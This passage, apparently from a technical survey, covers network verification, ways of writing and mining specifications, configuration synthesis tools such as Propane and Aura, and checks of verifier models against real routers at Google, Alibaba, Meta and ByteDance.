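Some properties depend on many packets over time. For example, a switch may keep a compact record of recent connections, and the record must never lose a connection too early. In *VeriLucid*, Sonchack, Zave and Rexford (2026) present a language in which programmers write a program and its specification together. Proving the connection-record property in this language took about a tenth as many lines as in the only other tool that could express it. They also proved that the published code of TurboFlow, a traffic-monitoring system, is incorrect.

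### Errors below the program

A correct P4 program can still misbehave if the compiler mistranslates it. Gauntlet looks for such errors through translation validation, which checks whether the compiler's output is equivalent to its input for a particular program. This is much easier than proving the compiler correct for all programs. *Gauntlet* (2020) reports that the tool found 96 bugs in eight months of testing, in the standard P4 compiler and in the parts that generate code for a software switch and for Tofino, a programmable chip. Developers confirmed all of them and had fixed 54 by publication. The standard compiler's developers now run Gauntlet in their routine tests.

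The switch's software and hardware can also be faulty. Google's engineers test for this with SwitchV, which uses a P4 program as a specification. The switches have fixed-function chips and don't run the program. *SwitchV* (Dak Albab, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of test. In the first, SwitchV sends the switch valid and invalid requests to change its tables and checks the responses. In the second, it takes table entries from a production network and uses an SMT solver to find a packet that matches each one. It then sends each packet through both the switch and a simulator running the P4 program, and reports any difference.

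SwitchV found 154 bugs in two switch systems under development. In 18 cases, the error was in the P4 model rather than the switch. When the team moved to a new chip, bugs reappeared in components that had already passed testing, partly because the new chip handled packets with expiring hop counters differently.

Many of the bugs were simple. Dak Albab and colleagues estimate that six basic tests would have caught about half of the bugs in the first system, but only 22% of those in the second, which the vendor was already testing.

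SwitchV tests real equipment, including parts that no verifier models, but it can't test every packet. In *Automated Switch Validation with Path-Complete Testing at Scale*, Nagy and Kheradmand (2025) report that the wider project had found more than 300 bugs by October 2025. One bug appeared when an IPv6 packet matched a certain access control entry, but not when an IPv4 packet did. Testing one packet per entry could therefore miss it, and the engineers caught it by luck.

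Nagy and Kheradmand propose testing every path through the P4 model. For one switch with about 800 table entries, this required two million packets, which took eight hours to generate and would take more than two days to run. Merging entries that perform the same kind of action reduced the test to 20,000 packets, which took seven minutes to generate. Merging is based on the assumption that similar entries probably trigger the same bugs, so it could miss an error that affects only one of them.

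### Programmable switches after Tofino

Tian and colleagues wrote in 2021 that programmable switches were widely deployed in Alibaba's edge networks, which had roughly a thousand sites. Intel stopped developing new generations of Tofino, its programmable switch chip, in 2023. It is unclear how many of the switches remain in use. Researchers still write programs for them, and VeriLucid code compiles to Tofino and its successor, Tofino 2.

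P4 is useful as a specification even for switches that can't run it. Nagy and Kheradmand write that an internal Google system for checking routing policies uses an incomplete switch simulation, separate from the P4 models that the company uses for testing switches. They propose replacing the simulation with the P4 models, so that engineers would verify the network against the same description they use to test the switches.

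## Writing and inferring specifications of what a network should do

Every verifier described so far checks a network against a specification that someone has to supply, and few networks have one. Engineers are used to tools that send a single packet and show its path, but a verifier needs rules that cover all packets, and such rules are easy to get wrong.

### Ambiguous and misleading requirements

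Take the requirement "hosts in set A should reach set B", where A and B are now groups of computers and not routers. Brown and colleagues, who develop Batfish, list four readings:

- every host in A can reach every host in B (∀a ∀b);
- some host in A can reach every host in B (∃a ∀b);
- every host in A can reach some host in B (∀a ∃b);
- some host in A can reach some host in B (∃a ∃b).

Suppose there are two clients and two servers, and a firewall blocks the second client from the first server. The first reading fails and the other three hold. If the servers are interchangeable, the third reading may be all the operator needs. The choice of packets and paths multiplies the number of readings, since the operator may care about all packets or only web traffic, and about every path or just one.

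Batfish originally accepted requirements as logical formulas with these quantifiers, but engineers found the formulas impractical to write. It now has a separate query for each common task, such as one for checking that clients can reach a service and another for checking that outsiders can't. A language model that translates requests into specifications could also ask operators which reading they mean.

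An unambiguous requirement can still be stronger than the engineer intended. If every packet from a host must reach a service, Batfish will find violations even in a correctly configured network. For example, the first switch would drop a packet with a forged source address, and the service's firewall might block one from a low source port, which is normally reserved for privileged programs. The host could also send a reply to a connection that the service never opened. These cases all violate the stated property, but a long list of them can hide a real fault. Engineers can't be expected to exclude every such case, because some come from a device's default behaviour or from configurations that another team manages.

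Batfish therefore narrows the search by default. When it checks that all hosts can reach each other, it starts only from interfaces that face hosts or the outside world, and uses only source addresses likely to occur there. It will miss a fault outside these limits unless the engineer widens the search.

A specification can also be too weak. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who must not advertise private addresses in 10.0.0.0/16 to other networks. A filter that blocks all of 10.0.0.0/8 passes verification, but it also blocks legitimate routes to the rest of that range. The verifier would catch this mistake only if the specification also listed the routes that must get through.

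### Kinds of specification

Operators can state requirements about the whole network, one router, a change or the way the network is built. The diamond network could have one of each:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| End-to-end invariant | Web traffic from A reaches 10.2.0.0/24 |
| Local contract | B rejects outside announcements for any part of 10.2.0.0/24 |
| Relational specification | Traffic from A to D moves to the path through C, and all other traffic keeps its path |
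| Design | Every router with an outside neighbour uses the same import filter |

The usual end-to-end invariants are reachability, isolation and waypointing, which requires traffic to pass through a particular device, such as a firewall. An invariant can stay the same when engineers replace the routing protocol, but a violation doesn't show which line of the configuration is wrong.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* defines a local contract as a true-or-false condition on how a router handles routes, such as whether it has a session with a neighbour, or whether it accepts, prefers or passes on a given route. Batfish users also run simpler local checks, for example that every routing policy a configuration refers to exists. Someone still has to show that the local contracts together produce the right behaviour across the network.

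### Specifying a change

Invariants are a poor way to check a network change, because the main requirement is that everything else stays the same. An invariant describes only one version of the network, so an engineer would have to list the path of all the traffic that should not change. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, studied a cloud provider's backbone with about a thousand routers and a million classes of traffic, where such a list is impractical. Their tool, Rela, instead compares the paths before and after the change.

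For the diamond, a specification in Rela's style would be:

```
shift    := { A.*D : any(A C D) }
nochange := { .*   : preserve }
change   := shift else nochange
```

The pattern `.*` matches any series of routers. The first line requires all traffic from A to D to use the path through C, and the other two require all other paths to stay as they were. If Z is the set of paths that a "preserve" rule covers, Rela checks that

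old paths ∩ Z = new paths ∩ Z.

It represents both sides as automata, much as NetKAT tools do, and lists any path that appears on only one side.

Raising the cost of the link A-B meets this specification but overloads the path through C, because the specification covers paths, not load. A "no change" specification also allows existing faults to remain.

Xu and colleagues describe a real change that took engineers four attempts over three weeks. The engineers wanted to stop traffic between two regions from passing through a third. The first attempt moved no traffic, because routers in the third region announced their routes with a high local preference. The second moved the traffic, but a typo also diverted traffic that should not have moved. The engineers noticed this, but only found on the third attempt that the traffic they had meant to move was still passing through one group of routers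 in the third region.

When the researchers ran Rela on the second attempt, it reported both errors at once, with 15 violations of the intended shift and 24 of the "no change" rule. On the first attempt, however, all 17 violations of that rule were harmless side effects or simulator errors, so the researchers had to add exceptions to the specification.

Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic of 97% of the high-risk changes that the provider's technical committee reviewed over about seven months. Specifications for 93% of all the changes needed fewer than ten terms, not counting exceptions for side effects. For half of the changes, the specification was just "no change", because the engineers were reorganising configurations without meaning to affect traffic. Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes, after a simulation that took 140 minutes. An experienced engineer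 can review only tens of traffic classes a day by hand, and some changes affect more than 10,000.

### Specifying a design

Schneider and Vanbever (2026) argue in *AXIOM* that verifiers are slow and give vague errors because they have to allow for every possible way of building a network. Their language, Axiom, lets operators state the design they have chosen. The checker then compares the configuration commands with that design without computing any forwarding tables.

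One example is a design in which every router has an iBGP session with every other, called a full mesh. Axiom turns the commands on two routers, r1 and r2, into Datalog facts:

```
Addr(r1, eth0, 5.0.0.1)       Asn(r1, 5)
Addr(r2, eth0, 5.0.0.2)       Asn(r2, 5)
IBgpSession(r1, r2, 5.0.0.2)
IBgpSession(r2, r1, 5.0.0.1)
```

The first two columns come directly from single commands. To derive a session, Axiom takes the neighbour's address from r1's configuration, looks up which router owns that address and checks that both routers belong to network number 5. A final rule requires a session between every pair of routers. If an engineer types 5.0.0.3 by mistake, Axiom points to that command and reports that no router has the address.

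Axiom avoids much of the difficulty that led Batfish's developers to abandon Datalog, because its rules describe only the commands that the design uses. Some difficulty remains because Axiom can't yet interpret the text patterns in some BGP filters, and ordered lists of filter rules are awkward to express.

Schneider and Vanbever tested Axiom on artificial configurations for real network layouts. Using 140 lines of design rules, it checked more than 4 million lines of configuration for a full mesh of 754 routers within five seconds. Batfish needed 12 minutes to read the same configurations and three more to simulate the network. In a more realistic design, where a few routers pass routes on to the rest, the configurations shrank to about 50,000 lines and Axiom took 0.3 seconds. A looser design that accepted several ways of distributing routes took 2.3 seconds to check, and Axiom reported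 only the symptom of an error.

This speed depends on assuming the design is correct. Suppose the design for the diamond requires B to reject announcements for 10.2.0.0/25 but omits the upper half of the server addresses. A configuration that follows the design passes, but the outside neighbour can still divert traffic for 10.2.0.200. Schneider and Vanbever reply that operators already trust their designs without checking them, and suggest validating the design with simulators and verifiers. Axiom also rejects working configurations that implement a different design.

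Older networks may not have a clear design to write down. Mahajan argues in *The bane of network operations* that networks are "evolved, not designed" because engineers add exceptions over the years until the original abstractions no longer fit. An Axiom design for such a network would need a rule for each exception, unless the engineers cleaned up the configurations first.

### Mining a specification from configurations

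An operator without a specification can try to infer one from the configurations already in use. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Config2Spec*, present a tool that finds every reachability, isolation, waypoint and load-balancing policy that holds for up to k link failures. It works as follows:

1. Config2Spec picks a set of failed links, uses Batfish to compute the forwarding tables, and lists all the policies that hold. These are the candidates.
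2. It picks other sets of failures and removes any candidate that no longer holds.
3. When this becomes slow at removing candidates, it uses Minesweeper to prove or refute the rest.
4. It stops when it has proved every remaining candidate.

Birkner and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five routers, seven links and two address ranges. Router 5 has a filter that drops packets for the first range on its link to router 2. If at most one link fails, there are eight possible environments. The policy "traffic from router 3 to the second range passes through router 1" holds in only one of them, so almost any sampled environment rules it out. The policy "router 5 is isolated from the first range" fails in only two, when a broken link sends the traffic around the filter. A few samples could easily miss both, but Minesweeper would find one of them. The final specification has nine reachability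 policies and one load-balancing policy.

None of these ten policies covers the isolation of router 5. If the operator installed the filter to isolate that router, Config2Spec has left out an intended rule because the network doesn't reliably enforce it.

The main difficulty with mining is that a mined specification may record an existing mistake as intended. If the filter at D in the diamond dropped web traffic by mistake, Config2Spec would list A as isolated from the servers. A verifier using that list would then reject a corrected filter.

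Birkner and colleagues call their specifications precise, meaning that they contain all the policies that hold in the model and no others. This precision is relative to the configuration and does not measure how many of the policies the operator wanted. Their experiments also show how imprecise a specification mined from a single environment would be. The table gives the share of policies found in the first environment that held under all the allowed failures.

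| Network | Routers | Up to one failure | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICS | 33 | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Columbus | 70 | 34% | 3% | 0.2% |
| US Carrier | 158 | 18% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Most pairs of routers in these networks don't have the four separate paths they would need to survive any three failures, so the low figures don't imply configuration errors.

There are usually too many mined policies for an operator to check for mistakes. Config2Spec found 3,962 policies for Internet2's ten routers when it allowed for one failure. Kang, Zhang and colleagues report that mined specifications can contain tens of thousands of statements about pairs of endpoints, and they designed their tool, NetMiner, to produce more readable ones. Mining can also be slow. For the 158-router network, Config2Spec took up to about three hours with OSPF and 14 hours with BGP.

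### Templates and learned contracts

Other tools look for patterns in the configuration text. *Finding Network Misconfigurations by Automatic Template Inference* (Kakarla, Tang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Selfstarter, which infers templates from similar pieces of configuration and flags the outliers. If nine routers have the same access control list and a tenth lacks one rule, the tenth is probably wrong. But as Schneider and Vanbever note, this checks consistency and not intent. The tool would flag the correct router if the other nine shared a mistake.

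Concord (Beckett, Yan and colleagues, 2026) learns contracts from example configurations and checks new configurations against them. It focuses on contracts that relate one setting to another, such as a requirement that the address in one command match the address in another. Concord needs no model of the routing protocols and can point to the faulty line, and its developers have deployed it in a cloud service for managing configurations. According to Schneider and Vanbever, its contracts can't express properties that depend on following connections across a network, such as whether all the routers in an area are connected. For both tools, precision is the share of alerts that are real mistakes, and engineers have to judge which alerts are real.

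Mining specifications also requires choosing what forms of rule to look for. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and Apostolaki (2026) use AI to propose the possible forms and a statistical search to find the rules that fit the data. Because their method works on noisy network measurements, it also allows rules that hold only approximately.

### Measuring what the tests cover

Even a correct set of tests may leave most of a network unchecked. Software development has a standard measure of this, *test coverage*, which is the share of a program that its tests exercise. *Putting network verification to good use* proposes a similar measure to help ordinary network engineers see how well their invariants test a network.

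*Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) presents NetCov, a tool that reports coverage for each line of a configuration. A line counts as covered if a test checks it directly or if it helps to produce a route that a test checks. NetCov works backwards from the tested route to the message that carried it, then to the policies that let the message through and the settings that created the session, including those on other routers.

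Researchers used NetCov to measure how much of Internet2's configuration three tests from earlier work covered. The tests checked that routers kept certain routes internal, rejected routes to private addresses and preferred routes from paying customers. Together they covered only 26% of the lines that NetCov could analyse. Another 28% of those lines, such as policies that no session used, could never take effect.

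The report also showed what to test next. One shared policy rejected five classes of unwanted routes, but the tests covered only one class. The researchers added tests for the other four classes, for the routes each neighbour may send, and for whether routers could reach each other's interfaces, which raised coverage to 43%. In an artificial data centre network, by contrast, three tests each covered more than 80% of the lines but only 85% together, because they mostly exercised the same lines.

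Testing every forwarding rule is not enough either. In Internet2, such a test would cover 41% of the configuration, because many lines matter only when a link fails or a neighbour sends a particular route. In the diamond, a test of A's route to the servers would not exercise the lines that set up B's session with the outside neighbour, which is where the fault begins. A coverage report would list those lines as untested, but it would not reveal a missing filter, because it covers only lines that exist. Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checks for the right result.

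SpecLens, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, gives more detail by calculating what each line must do for a verified property to hold. For the filter that blocked all of 10.0.0.0/8, it would show that blocking 10.0.0.0/16 is enough. In Internet2, only about 2% of the places in the configuration affected the routes for a given prefix. In a study with 15 professional operators and eight graduate students, these explanations improved accuracy by 52% and reduced the time taken by 23%. One operator instead relied on an AI assistant, which correctly explained what a line did on its own router but missed its effect further along the route. The operator then approved an unsafe change.

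## Generating configurations that meet a specification

A synthesizer searches for a configuration that meets a given specification. It often uses the same kind of solver as a verifier, which searches for an environment in which a given configuration violates the specification.

In Minesweeper's formula, N describes the network's stable states and P is the required property. Both depend on the configuration c and on the environment e, which here includes the packet. A verifier knows c and looks for an e that satisfies N(c, e) ∧ ¬P(c, e). A synthesizer looks for a c such that

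for every e, N(c, e) implies P(c, e).

Generating a configuration is usually harder than verifying one, because a single configuration has to work in every environment. As in Minesweeper, any property holds trivially if the routers never reach a stable state, so a synthesizer has to rule out such configurations separately.

### Filling in one filter

Suppose the operator of the diamond network has written every configuration except for one address range in the filter at B:

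```
for routes from the outside neighbour:
    reject any prefix inside [ ? ]
    accept everything else
```

The specification has two parts:

- Packets for 10.2.0.0/24 never leave through the outside neighbour, even if one link fails.
- B accepts every announced prefix that covers at least one address outside 10.2.0.0/24.

Without the second part, a filter that rejected everything would be a correct answer.

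One way to fill the hole is to alternate between proposing a range and verifying it. Each counterexample becomes a condition that later proposals must meet. Starting from the announcement that caused the original fault, the search might go like this:

| Proposed range | Counterexample | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2.0.0/25 | The neighbour announces 10.2.0.128/25 and draws away traffic for 10.2.0.200 | The range includes 10.2.0.128/25 |
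| 0.0.0.0/0 | B rejects 10.2.1.0/24, which contains no servers | The range leaves out 10.2.1.0/24 |
| 10.2.0.0/24 | None | |

The next larger range, 10.2.0.0/23, includes 10.2.1.0/24, so 10.2.0.0/24 is the only answer. Two counterexamples were enough to find it.

This filter accepts an announcement of 10.2.0.0/16, which covers the servers and many other addresses. That is harmless while B has its own route to 10.2.0.0/24, because the longer prefix takes precedence. But if A-C and B-D both fail, B loses that route and sends packets for the servers out of the network. Protection against any two failures would require B to both accept and reject 10.2.0.0/16, so the solver would report that no filter works.

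*NetComplete* (El-Hassany, Tsankov and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to whole networks. The operator supplies a sketch, which is a set of configurations with holes, and an SMT solver fills the holes. The tool can complete configurations for networks of up to 200 routers within a few minutes.

### Running a routing model backwards

Two years earlier, the same researchers had built SyNET, described in *Network-wide Configuration Synthesis* (El-Hassany, Tsankov and colleagues, 2016). It can work out most of the settings without a sketch. Like the first version of Batfish, SyNET uses a Datalog model of routing, but it works in reverse, starting from conditions on the forwarding tables and looking for configuration settings that would produce them.

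SyNET's example network has four routers, A, B, C and D, with a direct link between A and D. Two internal networks, N1 and N2, connect to D. Traffic from A to N1 must go through B and C, while traffic from A to N2 must use the direct link. OSPF can't do this alone, because it would send both kinds of traffic along the path to D with the lowest total link weight. SyNET therefore uses OSPF for N2 and gives A a static route for N1, which is a forwarding entry fixed in the configuration. SyNET took 10 seconds to find a configuration for this network.

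A synthesizer can't pass the Datalog rules directly to an SMT solver. In Datalog, a router has a route only if the rules derive one. A literal translation into logic would include a statement such as "if B has a route and A has a link to B, then A has a route", which still lets the solver give A a route that the rules don't derive. SyNET therefore makes the solver derive each required route from the rules in at most 20 steps. It also divides the model into eight layers and works down from the forwarding tables to the settings. If a lower layer can't produce what a higher one requires, SyNET goes back and tries a different solution.

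The table shows average run times with BGP, OSPF and static routes together. A traffic class is a group of packets with the same requirements. The nine-router network is Internet2, and the others are artificial grids.

| Routers | 1 traffic class | 5 traffic classes | 10 traffic classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 seconds | 23 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 25 | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 36 | 14 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.6 hours |
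| 49 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours | Over 24 hours |
| 64 | 1.8 hours | 7.4 hours | Over 24 hours |

None of these requirements covered link failures, which El-Hassany and colleagues expect would make synthesis slower still.

Finding an input that makes a Datalog program produce a given result is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always find one or prove that none exists. The problem becomes decidable if every setting comes from a finite set of values, which is a reasonable assumption for a network. But searching those values can still take impractically long. An OSPF cost can be any whole number from 1 to 65,535, so the diamond's four links alone allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

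Synthesizers therefore have to limit the search. El-Hassany and colleagues proved that any configuration SyNET returns meets the requirements in the Datalog model. However, SyNET may fail to find a configuration even when one exists, because it limits the number of steps and the amount of backtracking.

### Compiling path preferences to BGP

*Don't Mind the Gap* (Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues, 2016) presents Propane, which avoids a general search by generating only BGP configurations, from a purpose-built language. Operators use the language to describe and rank the paths that traffic may take. For example, `exit(R1 » R2 » Peer » Prov)` means that traffic should leave through router R1 if possible, then R2, then a partner network, and through a paid provider only as a last resort.

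The compiler combines these path patterns with a map of the network. Each node in the resulting graph represents a router and how much of each pattern a route announcement has matched so far. Under the generated configurations, routers record this progress in tags on the routes and use the tags to decide which routes to accept and prefer.

Failures make it hard to write configurations by hand that meet a specification. Beckett and colleagues describe a data centre with some services that outsiders must not reach. An operator might configure border router X not to advertise any route it receives from G or H, the two routers that lead to those services. If X's links to G and H both fail, X receives routes to the same services through other routers and advertises them outside the data centre. In Propane, the operator specifies that traffic for these services may follow only internal paths, and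 the compiler produces filters that enforce this under any combination of failures.

BGP cannot implement every policy. Suppose the diamond continues beyond D to a destination G:

```
     B       E
   /   \   /   \
  A      D       G
   \   /   \   /
     C       F
```

The operator prefers the path A-B-D-E-G and allows only A-C-D-F-G as a backup, so D normally prefers E. If A-B fails, D should switch to F. But route announcements travel from G towards A, so D never learns about the failure. Traffic then takes A-C-D-E-G, which the policy forbids. A filter at C could block that path, but A would then have no route, even though the permitted backup still works.

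Propane detects such conflicts at compile time and rejects the policy. Before it makes a router prefer one kind of route to another, it checks that no set of failures could make the preferred route lead to a worse outcome than the alternative. An exact check would be too slow, so Propane uses a conservative one that may reject some policies that BGP could implement.

Beckett and colleagues wrote the policies of a large cloud provider in 43 lines for its backbone and 31 for its data centres, not counting definitions such as lists of customers. They then used Propane to compile these policies for artificial networks with up to hundreds or thousands of routers. Compiling took less than nine minutes for the largest data centre and less than three for the largest backbone. These networks are far larger than SyNET's, but Propane doesn't have to set OSPF costs or coordinate several protocols.

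### Changing as little as possible

A solver may return any configuration that meets the specification, even one very different from the current one. In the diamond, costs of 7 on A-B and C-D and 13 on A-C and B-D would split the traffic as evenly as a cost of 10 on every link. An operator who asked only for a filter at B would have good reason to refuse new costs on all four links, because engineers would have to review and install every change. Mahajan asks whether synthesis is "stable" as a network evolves, and conjectures that engineers with foresight won't adopt tools that make later changes harder.

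A sketch limits unwanted changes because the solver can alter only the holes. Another approach is to give the solver a yes-or-no variable for each possible edit and ask for the solution with the fewest edits.

Propane's developers designed it for new networks. In a 2019 retrospective with the same title as their original paper, Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues describe Propane/AT, a successor that uses templates. It compiles data centre configurations up to 100 times faster and allows some changes to the network's layout without reinstalling every configuration. They still had no method for changing the policy, but suggested treating the new policy as a specification and repairing the existing configurations with as few commands as possible.

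*Practical Intent-driven Routing Configuration Synthesis* (Ramanathan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Aura, a synthesis tool that Meta had by then been running in production in some of its data centres for more than two years. Aura generates configurations in about a minute and a half, but installing them took up to 4.5 hours per switch on average, and about 20 hours or more for the slowest 5%.

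Aura therefore installs the rules for several policies on every switch in advance. Data centres are regular enough that a small set of path patterns, such as "rack switch, fabric switch, rack switch", covers almost everything an operator might want. A tag on each route selects its policy. Engineers can move one range of addresses to a new policy by changing the tag where the route starts, and can change it back if something goes wrong.

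Ramanathan and colleagues replayed a year of Meta's policy changes in a simulation. With Propane, the median change would have required reconfiguring 46.8% of switches, averaged over the year. With Aura, the figure was 2.1% even at the 90th percentile. The test is favourable to Aura because Meta designed it for its own network and kinds of change. In one real case, engineers wanted to allow backup routes through switches that were under maintenance. This took four lines and less than an hour with Aura, while three experienced engineers needed 30 days in regions without it.

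### What "correct by construction" covers

Beckett and colleagues call their approach "correct by construction" because the compiler is supposed to produce only configurations that meet the policy. That guarantee covers only the synthesizer's model and the specification it receives.

SyNET's proof is about a Datalog program, so El-Hassany and colleagues also ran the generated configurations on emulated Cisco routers. The paths matched the requirements in every experiment.

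Propane's guarantee assumes that no other protocol interferes with BGP, and that neighbouring networks follow the standard and honour agreements about tags. Even then, it may not hold when routers advertise several address ranges as one larger range, as they often do. After some failures, a router may attract traffic for a part of that range it can no longer reach. The compiler can't always prevent this, but it calculates a number of failures below which it cannot happen.

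The specification may also be incomplete or wrong. When Beckett and colleagues translated the cloud provider's written policies, the backbone's operator pointed out a rule that was missing from the document. Propane would have implemented the policy without that rule. At Meta, an engineer used Aura to create a route to a server but entered an address that belonged to a switch. The validation software confirmed that the route spread as requested, and traffic for the switch went to the server.

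Meta's engineers check the compiler's output by loading the generated configurations into containers that run the company's own switch software and comparing the resulting routes with the policy. These tests found mistakes in the policies, the compiler and the BGP software, so a synthesizer's output can need an independent check, much as a language model's does.

### Getting from one configuration to another

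Even if the old and new configurations are both correct, the network may be unsafe during the change, because engineers can't update every router at the same instant. Possible results include loops, lost packets and access control violations, according to the abstract of a talk at ECOOP (2015), a programming conference.

Suppose the diamond's operator is connecting B to the outside neighbour for the first time. This takes two commands, one to start the BGP session and one to install the filter found above. The network is safe before either command runs and after both have run, but if the session starts first, the neighbour can draw away server traffic until the filter is in place. Installing the filter first avoids this problem.

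Larger changes have too many possible orders to test them all, since even twenty commands can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. *Snowcap* (Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever, 2021) presents a tool that learns from failed attempts. When an order violates the specification, Snowcap identifies the commands responsible and avoids putting them in that order again. In the example, after one failure it would install the filter before starting the session. Operators can also state preferences, such as moving as little traffic as possible during the change. Snowcap finds a valid order in a few seconds at most, even for large networks. *AllSynth* describes a method that computes every correct order and stores them in binary decision diagrams, so an operator could choose among them.

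Sometimes no order is safe. Suppose the operator wants to double the cost of every link in the diamond from 10 to 20, to leave room for finer adjustments later. Traffic splits evenly before and after the change. But whichever link changes first raises the cost of its path, so all the traffic moves to the other path and overloads it. The operator would have to wait until users send less traffic.

Ramanathan and colleagues object that moving through a series of intermediate configurations takes too long on a network as large as Meta's. When Meta has to reconfigure a switch, its engineers first drain it by moving live traffic to other switches. They then enable the new path, wait tens of minutes for BGP to settle, and check that the new routes have spread before letting traffic return. Draining requires spare capacity elsewhere. In the diamond, draining B would overload the path through C.

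## Differences between a verifier's model and real routers

A verifier can prove a property of its model and still be wrong about the network, because real routers may interpret the configuration differently. Suppose the filter at D in the diamond network has only one rule, which permits web traffic to the servers. Routers from some manufacturers drop packets that match no rule, while others let them through. If the verifier's model drops such packets but D lets them through, the verifier will prove that only web traffic can reach the servers, when all traffic can.

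### Where models go wrong

Some models are incomplete. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from production routers, and all failed at the parsing stage because they used unsupported features. The researchers then wrote six small configurations of 62 to 82 lines, and Batfish did not recognise 38 to 42 lines in each. Some of these lines only controlled things like the router's indicator lights, but others could change where packets go because they turned on MPLS, which forwards packets by label instead of by address.

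Router makers also leave many cases undocumented. For example, because of a typo, a configuration may tell B to apply a nonexistent policy to its outside neighbour's routes. B might then accept every route or reject them all. A model that rejects them all would indicate that the neighbour cannot divert server traffic, even if the real router accepts them. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's modelling problems came from undocumented cases like this, and few from differences between minor software versions.

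Router makers also implement the same protocol differently. In *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (2020), Ye, Yu and colleagues list eight differences they found while building Hoyan, Alibaba's verifier. Five are below, with the share of devices in Alibaba's wide-area network that each could affect.

| Behaviour that depends on the maker | Devices |
|---|---|
| Whether packets that match no filter rule get through | 87.5% |
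| Whether the router accepts routes that match no policy | 82.8% |
| Whether the router passes on the tags attached to a route | 63.9% |
| Whether the router copies a default route from one protocol to another | 13.3% |
| Whether a network's number may appear twice in a route's path | 8.6% |

This last kind of difference caused an incident at ByteDance, which Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Crescent*. An engineer lengthened a route's path by adding a network number to it, but used the number of the company's own wide-area network. Routers normally reject a route whose path contains their own network's number, because it suggests a loop. Some vendors' routers apply this check only to routes from other networks. One such router accepted the route and passed it to the rest of the wide-area network, where another vendor's routers dropped it.

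Router software also has bugs. Krentsel and colleagues report a case from Google's network in which one vendor's router sent an unusual but valid BGP message that crashed another vendor's routing software and caused a partial outage. A model of how BGP should work would not predict the crash.

### Finding bugs in verifiers

Verifiers have bugs of their own. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that looks for them automatically. It generates configurations and runs each one both in the verifier and on a small virtual network of real Cisco and Juniper router software. It then compares the routing tables and treats any difference as a bug in the verifier's model. SwitchV, by contrast, mainly uses a model to find bugs in switches.

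Random configurations are poor tests because they often refer to policies that don't exist or give neighbouring routers addresses that don't match, so the routers exchange few routes. Metha therefore starts from a consistent network. For each numerical setting, it tries only the minimum, the maximum and one value in between, and it chooses tests so that every pair of settings appears together at least once. A network of four routers required 1,794 tests of about two minutes each. When the tables differ, Metha removes statements and tests again until it has the smallest configuration that still triggers the bug.

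These tests found 20 bugs in Batfish, while the same number of random configurations found three. Starting from consistent networks made the most difference and was enough to find 16. Each bug that Metha found depended on only one or two configuration statements, which suggests that testing pairs is a good strategy. However, Metha doesn't systematically test combinations of three, so it could miss bugs that depend on three statements.

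In longer experiments, Metha found 62 bugs: 29 in Batfish, 30 in NV (a language for modelling routing protocols), and three in the BGP simulator C-BGP. Ten caused a crash, and the other 52 would make the tool give a wrong answer without warning. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all the bugs in their tools.

Birkner and colleagues show how one silent bug could hide a security problem. In their example, a company's network is divided into zones, and no other zone may reach zone 51, which hosts critical infrastructure. Filters at the edge of each zone enforce this, but someone forgot the filter in zone 10. Zone 10's router also has an old command that makes it advertise half of all internet addresses as a single range if the router has a BGP route to any part of that range. A router that advertises a combined range also discards packets for any part of it to which it has no more specific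 route.

Zone 10's router has no BGP route in the range, so the command does nothing, and traffic from zone 10 reaches zone 51. But Batfish activated the command because of a route from a different source. The router in its model therefore discarded the traffic, and Batfish reported that zone 51 was isolated. Another bug could make a router in use appear to carry no traffic, and an engineer might then restart it.

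### Comparing the model with real behaviour

Batfish's developers have run similar comparisons since about 2019. Network engineers build small emulated networks that use a feature in both recommended and non-recommended ways. They record the resulting routes and what happens to test packets, and the developers check that Batfish gives the same results. The developers repeat these checks daily, along with checks against data from live networks, so that changes to Batfish's code are less likely to bring back old errors. Batfish also has separate programs for following sets of packets and single packets, and the developers test them against each other.

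Brown and colleagues say that this has greatly reduced modelling errors but does not guarantee that the model matches reality, because engineers have to think of the unusual cases. They add that Batfish can be useful even with an imperfect model. For example, it can find policies that a configuration uses but never defines, even if its model is wrong about what a router would do without them.

Hoyan compares its predictions with the routes in Alibaba's live network. When they differ, the cause is hard to find because the difference may appear several routers away from it. Suppose four routers are connected in a row. Router 1 attaches a tag to its route to 10.0.0.0/8, and router 4 accepts only tagged routes. Router 2 comes from a maker whose routers remove tags by default, but Hoyan's model of router 2 keeps the tag. Hoyan therefore predicts that router 4 has the route, but the real router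 4 doesn't.

Comparing only which routes each router has would point to router 4. Hoyan also compares each route's tags and other attributes, so it detects a difference at router 3. The messages between routers 2 and 3 then show that router 2 removed the tag. If router 3 added the same tag again, all the routing tables would match, and without these messages the error would stay hidden until someone changed router 3's policy.

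Hoyan usually narrows the cause to around ten lines of configuration, and an engineer then corrects the model by hand. Correcting each of the eight differences took 13 to 66 lines of code. Before Alibaba started these comparisons, Hoyan's accuracy was below 60% for 79% of address ranges. Ye and colleagues report that it later rose to nearly 100%. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%.

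This accuracy applies to behaviour that already occurs in the live network. When a planned change uses a command for the first time, Hoyan has nothing to compare its model with. Gao and colleagues report that many of the differences between makers' routers that caused incidents at ByteDance were undocumented and had never appeared in the company's network.

### Running the routers' own software

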